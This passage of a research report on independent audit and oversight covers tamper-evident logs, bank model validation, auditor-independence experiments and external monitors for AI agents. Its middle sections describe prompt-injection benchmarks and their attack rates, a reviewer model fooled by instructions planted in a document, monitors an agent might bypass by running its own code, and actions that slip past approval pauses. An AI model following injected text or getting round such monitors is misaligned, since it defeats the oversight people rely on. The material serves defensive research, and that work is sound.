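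But closeness also brings knowledge and access. An engineer who installed the purchasing agent knows about the forgotten second payment card, which an outside auditor may never think to ask about. Suppose that working alongside the firm's staff raises the independent auditor's chance of discovering a problem from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the chance of reporting it from 0.9 to 0.7. The chance of doing both, which is the product of the two, rises from 0.54 to 0.56, so the gain in discovery slightly outweighs the loss of independence. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, report that members of audit committees, who evaluate a company's auditors, value good communication about as much as accurate opinions. This is weak evidence for closeness, since a client may also enjoy talking to a lenient auditor.

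A firm can often get knowledge without giving up independence. It can give outside auditors a legal right to see records and question staff, so they don't have to be agreeable to get access. It can also use both kinds of auditor. If the two in the table fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one of them finds and reports the breach is 1 − (0.60 × 0.46), or about 72%. The gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same things or if the firm can put pressure on both.

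### Records that reveal changes

An independent auditor who arrives after the event still needs records that nobody has rewritten. Bookkeepers used to write in ink and correct a mistake with a new entry, so any erasure was suspicious. A tamper-evident log similarly makes later changes to computer records detectable.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number. The same data always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data that gives it too, or to work back from the number to the data. To chain a log, the computer hashes each entry together with the previous hash:

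hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

If someone changes entry 40 from $600 to $400, h₄₀ changes, and so does every later hash. But someone who controls the computer can recalculate them all. The chain exposes the change only if another party has a copy of a later hash. A bank that received h₅₀ could detect a change to any of the first 50 entries.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, protected entries made between such reports. The logging computer and a trusted second computer begin with the same secret key, k₁. In simplified form, the logging computer then does the following for each entry:

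1. It adds the entry to the chain and calculates the new hash.
2. It uses the current key to calculate a seal, a number that nobody can produce without that key.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, so that kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ), and erases the old key.

Suppose an attacker takes over the logging computer just before entry 60. The attacker finds k₆₀ but cannot compute k₅₉ or any earlier key from it. Changing entry 40 would require a new seal made with k₄₀, which the attacker does not have, so the trusted computer will detect the change when it recalculates the seals from k₁. From entry 60 onward, the attacker has the right keys and can write anything. Schneier and Kelsey accepted that no security measure could protect those later entries.

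The attacker can also delete old entries. Cryptography cannot prevent this, but it can make a gap visible. If the attacker cuts off the log after entry 50, nobody can add convincing new entries without k₅₁. The log then stops, as it would after a crash, so the trusted computer should expect regular reports and treat a missing one as a warning.

This protects an honest operator against a later break-in. A dishonest operator can keep a copy of k₁ from the beginning and rewrite everything, so outsiders need a way to check the operator too. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a log that allows this. The operator regularly gives outsiders a single hash that commits it to the whole log so far. The operator must later be able to prove that a particular entry is in the log and that the current log extends the earlier one without changing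 it.

The design arranges the hashes in a tree. With eight entries, the computer hashes each one, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top hash remains. To prove that entry 3 is present, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. An outsider can use these and entry 3 to calculate the top hash, then compare it with the one the operator published. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. In a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that an entry was present, while an ordinary chain might need 800 megabytes.

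Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013, applies this to the web. A browser recognises a genuine website by its certificate, which a company called a certificate authority issues. If an authority makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over, it can issue a certificate that lets an impostor pose as a bank. Under the scheme, authorities submit certificates to public logs, which the bank can watch for certificates in its name. Other outsiders check that the log operators never remove or alter an entry. An operator could still show one consistent log to browsers and another to the bank, so the outsiders also have to compare the top hashes they receive.

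### An intact log can still be false

None of these methods tests whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the purchasing agent reports that 40 boxes of paper arrived when only 30 did, the log will preserve the false count. An unbroken chain of hashes may make the error more convincing to a careless auditor.

Clark and Wilson noted that a computer usually cannot observe the outside world, so they relied on segregation of duties. A warehouse clerk who counts the boxes does not have to accept the agent's number. An auditor can also count the stock at the end of the year and compare it with the records. Certificate Transparency similarly depends on the bank, because the bank knows whether it asked for a certificate and the log's operator does not.

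A log can also mislead by leaving things out. If the agent uses a second card that nobody recorded, every entry in the log may be true and the total still wrong. The equivalent problem for web certificates is an authority that issues one without logging it, so several major browsers reject certificates that lack a log's signed promise to include them. A bank could likewise refuse any payment that lacks a receipt from an independent log. The bank's enforcement would then make the record more complete, even though the bank and the log's operator would remain separate organisations.

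### The three lines model

Large organisations often divide the work of managing and checking risk according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promoted in 2013 as the "three lines of defence" and revised in 2020. The managers who run a business activity are responsible for its risks and controls. Specialists in risk and compliance advise them, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board. External auditors and regulators are outside the three lines.

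At a bank that used a purchasing agent, the procurement manager would set the agent's limits, risk staff would test whether those limits worked, and internal auditors would examine both the manager's controls and the risk staff's tests. The 2020 version lets organisations partly combine the jobs of managers and risk specialists, but keeps internal audit independent of management. The institute added that auditors still need regular contact with managers to understand the business.

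The three lines of defence model did not prevent serious failures at banks. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that banks had blurred the boundaries between the lines and that the staff who earned revenue had dominated those who checked them. *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) added that risk specialists often lacked independence or expertise and that internal auditors' assessments of risk could be inadequate and subjective. It proposed treating external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line, in close contact with internal audit.

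All three lines work for the same organisation. Internal auditors who report to the board have some protection from managers, but little from a board that does not want bad news. Internal audit is therefore a doubtful replacement for outside supervision. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reports that risk managers in the United States fear this replacement is happening and could compromise the auditors' independence.

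### Independent validation of bank models

US bank supervisors apply similar ideas to models, such as the statistical formulas that estimate whether borrowers will repay. For 15 years, their main guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC withdrew its own version of the 2011 text in a bulletin of the same date, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

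The agencies kept the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The experts need suitable knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on their findings. DeAngelo's formula leaves out standing because it covers only whether the auditor finds a problem and reports it. If a bank acts on only half of the reports it receives, a 0.54 chance that the auditor finds and reports a problem becomes a 0.27 chance that the bank corrects it.

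Independence now depends less on organisational structure. The agencies state that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. A speaker in ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* sees this as a greater emphasis on rigour. The new approach differs in degree from the 2011 guidance, under which validators were generally supposed to have no part in developing or using the model, but banks were also supposed to judge independence by actions and outcomes. Under the new guidance, banks should still manage conflicting incentives between developers and validators. Internal auditors generally evaluate whether the whole process is working and do not repeat the validation.

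The agencies call the guidance unenforceable and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple rule-based software, such as software that applies a fixed $500 limit.

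The OCC (2026) addressed the exclusion of AI in November with a framework for its examiners. The framework bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of a failure, so a simple agent authorized to start payments may need more independent validation than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Like the April guidance, it creates no new requirements, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the three agencies have nevertheless questioned banks about the limits on their AI agents and whether anyone can audit the agents' decisions.

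Statistical models are usually validated before first use, but this suits AI agents less well. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes the OCC's concern that a one-time check may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes when a supplier updates the model or someone edits its prompts. A bank then has to rely more on records of what the agent does once it is in use. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises that banks may need records of approvals and interventions to show that human oversight worked, and records of system activity to show that an agent stayed within its authority.

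## Proofs and controlled tests of enforcement outside the AI agent

Records of an agent's actions cannot show whether the software around it would have stopped it from going further. Engineers can investigate this by proving that the software follows its specification, or by giving agents the chance to break the rules and counting how often they succeed.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof about a working system concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the most privileged part of an operating system, and Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be there. In 2009, Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave only as an abstract specification allows. They verified each step with Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs.

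Later proofs dealt with isolation. A program on seL4 can use an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that names the object and the permitted operations. The integrity theorem states that a program can change only what the system's access policy allows. The confidentiality theorem states that, in a suitably partitioned system, a program cannot learn another partition's data through storage the kernel manages. Researchers could prove how far rights can spread in seL4 because its set of commands is fixed, although Harrison and colleagues had shown that no test can detect leaking rights in every possible system.

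The proofs assume that the processor and memory work as modelled and that the kernel's start-up code is correct. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. The designer must switch this ability off, restrict it with extra hardware or trust the software that controls the device. The proofs also apply only to particular kernel versions on particular processors, and the confidentiality theorem does not cover signals that one program sends to another by varying its timing.

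The proofs also cannot correct a bad configuration, such as one that gives the purchasing agent a capability to write to the memory that holds its $500 limit.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, which helps explain why so few organisations have tried anything similar.

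### Proofs written by a language model

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes how the company's model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification firm. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs large numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes.

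Such testing can cover only some of the possible inputs. Claude turned the existing tests into theorems that cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any such input, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news story in Russian, lists some of the bugs Claude found in the process. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory.

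Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a language model can write proofs without breaking the rule that nobody should approve their own work. A small, separate program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, so the model's mistakes waste time but do not produce false theorems. In Anthropic's project, this checker was Rocq. Claude could propose any proof but had no control over whether Rocq accepted it, which makes the project a good example of enforcement outside an AI system.

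The checker does not test whether the theorem is worth proving. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone first has to specify how the software should behave. A payment program that always paid the wrong supplier and then exited normally would satisfy the theorems about crashes. The seL4 proofs establish much more, because they cover everything the kernel does.

Another Anthropic experiment gives some idea of how much the specification matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by trying to prove informally that the code was correct. It found eight when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. Some of this gain is probably artificial, because the researchers supplied the exact rule each bug broke, which told the model what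 to look for.

The library proofs also cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running in a model of Linux. A single-threaded program does one thing at a time, so the proofs do not cover faults like the one that let two simultaneous purchases exceed the $500 budget.

### An authorization check proved in Lean

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, apply proof to the decision whether an AI agent may make a particular tool call. In their main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. The monitor checks that a designated program has removed the private fields and that the address comes from a designated directory. It also checks that two separate permission lists, one for the user and one for the application, both still allow an attempt. It deducts the attempt before the mail tool runs, so even a failed send uses up the permission.

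Agenra also checks what happens when someone changes the policy. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each, and the monitor uses the first permission on its list that fits. Someone then widens the first permission, expecting the agent to be able to do more:

| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| **Before:** B once; A once | both allowed | second deletion refused |
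| **After:** A or B once; A once | deletion of B refused | both allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission and leaves none for B. The wider policy therefore breaks a legitimate task and allows a new, possibly harmful one. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 such changes to test their checks. The checks certified all 21 changes that kept every legitimate task working and none of the 30 that broke one. A change that passes may still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's limit to two sends keeps every old task working but also lets the agent send her the report twice.

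Agenra's core consists of functions written and proved in Lean. The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core, the Lean compiler and runtime, or the declarations of what each tool does. They also assume that calls arrive one at a time. The most serious gap for independence is in the Python code. Agenra protects its policy through object identity within a single Python process, which does not isolate the policy from arbitrary Python code. An agent that could run its own code in that process might be able to reach the policy even though the Lean proofs still hold.

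Trusted components do fail. The blog post *who watches the watchers* describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a compression library, that exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, on which Agenra also relies. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's code review found flaws in Caliptra, a root of trust built into chips, in the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run in the kernel, and in the Rust compiler. Many proofs about higher-level software would assume that components like these work correctly. A proof that lists them is still useful, because inspectors then know where mistakes could remain.

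### What AgentDojo measures

A proof that an agent cannot break a rule does not show how much work the agent can still do. Tests can measure both. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, simulates banking, travel booking, office software and the chat service Slack, and gives an agent 97 tasks to carry out. Its attack cases add prompt injections to the material the agent reads during a task. Researchers report how many of these attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes without an attack.

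*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor of the same name on AgentDojo. Hempel and colleagues also ran CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor called FORGE.

| Defence | Agent's model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
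| None | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | GPT-4.1 | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | GPT-4o | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Repeating the request, plus FORGE with its own policy | GPT-4o | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| Repeating the request, plus FORGE with a stricter policy | GPT-4o | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The two sets of figures do not show whether Kairos is better than FORGE, because the tests differed. The GPT-4.1 rows come from 629 attack cases that Hempel and colleagues ran once for each defence. The GPT-4o rows are averages over five rounds of 949 runs under a different attack. Palumbo and colleagues also started from an agent with a simple defence, which repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

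### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose the firm's owner asks the purchasing agent to pay the latest invoice in the inbox. One model receives the owner's request, but not the email, and writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and supplies these details. A malicious email could supply a false account number, but it could not add a step that sends the firm's price list to a competitor. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, so a policy can block payment to an account number that came from an email.

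The same separation explains many of the lost tasks. The first model has to choose the steps before anyone has read the email, so it cannot handle a task whose next step depends on what the email says. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of a second benchmark, AgentDyn, because AgentDyn's tasks are open-ended in this way.

The 38% figure may understate what CaMeL can do in practice, because it comes from a team testing a rival system and nobody was available during the test to approve blocked actions. In an office, the owner could confirm the account number and let the payment go ahead. CaMeL is also expensive to run, because its models read about 2.8 times as much text as those in an ordinary agent and write about 2.7 times as much, according to its designers' estimate, reported by Hempel and colleagues.

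### FORGE tracks what influenced each action

FORGE adds code to the software around the agent, at the points where it calls a model or a tool. This code sends each proposed action to a separate monitor and waits for its decision. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the agent may attempt anything and that whatever it reads may be hostile. They trust the added code, the monitor and the policy.

The monitor keeps a graph of events, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. A rule can then block an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a secret file may have influenced it. This is more precise than Schneider's example of forbidding all messages after a program reads a secret file, because the agent can still write to outsiders about public documents.

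The two FORGE rows in the table differ only in the policy. The stricter policy, from an earlier system, FIDES, blocks consequential actions once untrusted text could have influenced them. FORGE's own policy checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. It nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, with little difference in successful attacks. The monitor was in the same place both times, so the number of lost tasks depended heavily on the policy.

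AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocks the harmful action. Excluding those cases, the attack success rate under FORGE's own policy falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successes involve only the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. With FORGE, the average run took 7.70 seconds instead of 5.93, partly because agents tried again after a refusal.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action goes through the added code. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to run its own code could communicate in ways the added code does not cover.

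### Kairos holds uncertain actions back

Kairos closes this gap by putting the monitor at the edge of a virtual machine that contains the whole agent. File changes and network requests have to cross that edge, whether they come from an approved tool or a script the agent wrote.

The monitor first refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if its important details, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and any sensitive data in it is allowed to go to its destination. It holds everything else, much like the edit automaton that Ligatti and colleagues described. A held change to a file goes into a temporary copy, and a held request waits to be sent, while the agent carries on as if both had gone through. A second language model then reviews the held actions, together with what the agent did next, and releases or refuses them. If the agent needs a real reply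 before it can continue, the second model has to decide immediately.

The agent completed 85.1% of its tasks when Kairos held uncertain actions for review, but only 42.7% when Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse them all. About as many attacks succeeded either way.

The reviewer is also a weakness, because it has to read untrusted text to judge the held actions. Hempel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both agent and reviewer in their main test, so the two could fail together. In a further test, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, another language model rewrote each attack over six rounds to get past the defence. Attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's. The attacking model's only feedback was whether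 each attempt had worked. Someone who studied the design of Kairos could probably do better, so 8.8% is a lower bound.

On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7% and hardly affected task completion when there was no attack. During attacks, however, it lowered task completion from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often depended on actions that the monitor was still holding.

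None of these benchmarks tested enforcement at the edge of the virtual machine. AgentDojo's tools are simulations inside one program, with no real files or network to protect, so Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that reported each simulated tool call to Kairos. The success rates therefore measure the policy and the reviewer. A monitor inside the agent's own software would have scored the same given the same reports and rules. The case for placing the monitor outside the agent rests on the design and its assumptions, including that the agent cannot escape the virtual machine. In separate measurements, the monitor added only about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request.

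### Refusals can leak information

In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) points out that a refusal can reveal information. Suppose a misled agent requests an employee's disciplinary record, and the monitor refuses because the record is confidential. The refusal reveals that the record exists, even though the agent hasn't read it. If the agent then tells an outsider that the record exists, a monitor that tracks only the data returned by successful requests will not flag the message.

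Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor runs in a separate process between the agent and its tools. It records every refusal and treats the agent's next call as possibly influenced by that refusal, which is a reason to block the call. Chinaei assumes that an attacker can plant text in what the agent reads but cannot alter or bypass the monitor.

The evidence for this monitor is slight. Chinaei wrote three attack scenarios by hand, each designed so that blocking it required one feature that the new monitor had and a simpler one lacked. The new monitor blocked all three attacks and the simpler one blocked none, but the test's design made this result almost inevitable. The tests did not involve a language model. Each check took less than a millisecond, but Chinaei did not measure how often the monitor blocks legitimate work.

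An honest agent that meets a refusal will usually try something else, and under Chinaei's rule the monitor would block that attempt too. Read literally, the published algorithm then counts the second refusal as a reason to block the third call, so one refusal could end the agent's work. FORGE instead relies on agents being able to try again after a refusal. Palumbo and colleagues tested it on a group of agents that must get a supervisor's approval before looking up drug labels to assess side effects. FORGE refused 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials and told the agents why. The agents then obtained approval, tried again and reached the right answer in all 15 trials. Under Chinaei's rule, the monitor would have blocked their requests for approval.

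A designer therefore has to decide how much a refusal should reveal. A message such as "payments over $200 need approval" is harmless if the agent already has the rule. If the agent requests a confidential record, the monitor could give the same reply whether or not the record exists, but this would make it harder for the agent to correct a mistake.

### The same rule in different places

Most of these tests compare an agent that has a monitor with one that doesn't, or one monitor with another. To find out whether a control should be outside the agent, researchers need to compare enforcing the same rule inside and outside it. Two of the projects come close to doing this.

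Palumbo and colleagues used a customer-service benchmark with 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. Agents had to follow long written rules about bookings, cancellations and refunds. All of them received the rules in their instructions, and in half the runs FORGE enforced a formal version as well. The researchers ran each task four times in each condition, with three different models:

| | Rules in the instructions only | Rules also enforced outside |
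|---|---|---|
| **Airline tasks completed** | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| **Retail tasks completed** | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Enforcement made agents more successful here, because breaking a rule often meant failing the task, and an agent could correct itself after a refusal. GPT-5.2's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. Median run time rose by less than 7% and average cost by less than 4%.

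In a smaller test, an agent instructed not to disclose secret data disclosed it in all five attacked runs without FORGE and in none with FORGE. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, since an attack that works 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

These comparisons are good evidence that written instructions are a weak control, but they do not test a working check inside the agent's software against a working check outside it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) comes closer by studying the approval steps built into the software frameworks developers use to build agents.

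An approval step is supposed to pause the agent until a person decides, but many frameworks carry out several requests at once. Suppose the purchasing agent asks the owner to approve an order and places the order in the same step. The framework may pause the approval request but let the order go ahead, so the firm has already bought the goods when the owner refuses. Khan examined six frameworks, and all five that have an approval step before the action allowed this failure.

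Khan then ran four language models in one of the frameworks, LangGraph, on three tasks chosen because they tend to trigger the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the action took place during the pause. When Khan repeated the runs with every action passing through a separate program, SoundGate, the number fell to zero. SoundGate added about one millisecond to each action that changed something, and it refused no legitimate actions in a separate set of customer-service tasks.

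The study did not test attacks, and its 18% figure does not estimate how often the failure happens in practice. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o and zero for DeepSeek's model. It depended entirely on how often the model made both requests in one step, because the action went ahead every time it did. On customer-service tasks that Khan had not written, the models mostly made such requests one after another. But when a task naturally called for two consequential actions, such as releasing new software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. A firm using the built-in approval step would therefore depend on the model to make such requests separately.

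SoundGate is outside the framework, but it succeeds mainly because it covers every action. Khan acknowledges that a framework could get the same protection by holding every action in a step until the person decides, though fewer things would then run in parallel. The external gate's practical advantage is that it works with all six frameworks and does not depend on each developer's repairs. Every action must still pass through it. Khan offers two ways for the operating system to enforce this for network traffic, but other channels, such as shared files, need their own restrictions.

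The agent could not change the rule it was supposed to follow in any of these experiments, so the tests show how well agents get past fixed checks, mostly with attacks that researchers already knew. A more direct experiment would give agents the same $500 spending limit in a file they can edit, in a check inside their own software, and at a simulated bank. It would use tasks that are easier to finish by overspending and record how often agents exceeded the limit and how often they changed it first.

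## Experiments and statistical studies of auditor independence

Moving a check outside an AI agent can stop the agent from tampering with it, but the people who run the check may still depend on whoever profits from the agent. Researchers have studied this dependence mainly in human auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the most informative experiment, which changed who chose, paid and rechecked the pollution auditors of industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

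### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began to require a yearly audit from plants that were likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons of the year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the measurements and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported.

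The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. Duflo and colleagues left 240 of them, the control group, under the existing system and placed the other 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
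- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure 20% of the readings again.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Even a 20% sample can deter fraud. If the colleges picked readings independently, an auditor who invented ten of them would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one measured again. A mismatch would not prove fraud, because pollution varies from day to day and the typical recheck came ten days after the audit, so the researchers compared averages over many readings.

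Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of control plants. They did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator. This gave the researchers an independent measurement to set against the auditors' reports in both groups:

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Excess of readings reported within the legal limit over those actually within it** | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
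| **Average error in auditors' readings, in standard deviations** | 0.30 too low | 0.09 too low |
| **Dust readings reported just under the limit** | 73% | 39% |
| **Dust readings actually just under the limit** | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

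To test whether the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors, Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both systems at once (15 firms in the second year). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it audited a plant under the new system. A comparison of the firms' readings with the colleges' measurements pointed the same way, but the estimated difference was too imprecise to rule out chance.

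### Why the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not they had filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut. (J-PAL is the experimenters' research network.) Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The effect on air pollution was small and may have been zero.

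The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This is probably because the regulator was likely to act on better information only when it concerned those plants. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For a reading less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

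The average also depends on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also very high.

### Four changes at once

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

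Reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the pay incentive may have made reports more accurate. This comparison over time assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the start of the second year. There is also tentative evidence that the rechecks helped. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked reported more accurately at control plants too, perhaps because they realised that someone might recheck those readings as well.

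Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, or share the money with the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with rechecks. If the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements, a randomly assigned auditor might still skip them. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it, because no group had, for example, random assignment without rechecks.

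It also lasted only two years. Given longer, the colleges that did the rechecks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

### Bias without intent

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call moral seduction. This differs from deliberate falsification, as when an auditor writes down a pollution reading without taking a sample.

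Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether conflicts of interest bias judgment in three experiments. The first involved 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases about questions that accounting rules don't clearly settle, such as when to count revenue. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into it. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those assigned to the investor 21%.

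This was a weak intervention, since the auditors had no real client and nothing to gain. It still changed their decisions, even though the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The experiment does not show which group was closer to the truth, because the cases had no correct answers, so the investor's auditors may have been too strict. When the auditors had to give their own figures for the accounts, the difference between the groups was also small enough to be due to chance.

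In the second experiment, members of the public and students worked in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser to each side. After giving their clients a public opinion, the advisers privately estimated what the company was worth. They were instructed to be impartial and earned extra money if their estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

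The advisers recognized that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated the effect. On average, the sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by $0.9 million, and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. Together, these account for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two groups' estimates. In the third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were.

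Moore and colleagues also varied how the advisers were paid. Some received a flat fee, some a share of the client's result, and some only the hope of future work. The private estimates did not differ significantly between these arrangements. In the third experiment, whether advisers had chatted with their clients, sat beside them or never met them made no significant difference either. However, each combination of role and condition had only about nine advisers, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

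A flat fee alone may therefore do little to reduce bias in an auditor who still thinks of the audited party as the client. The Gujarat results are consistent with this, since the new system there changed much more than the fee, and the auditors were supposed to report measurements. Auditors can deceive themselves more easily when they have to judge the value of an asset that nobody has recently sold. The threat of punishment is also less useful then, because auditors who believe their own figures see no reason to change them.

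### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The auditors in the first of those experiments had all recently left Arthur Andersen, once one of the largest accounting firms in the world. Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after heavy losses and allegations of accounting fraud. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* reports that Enron's 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings. Andersen's part in the scandal destroyed the firm too, and 28,000 of its employees lost their jobs. A court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

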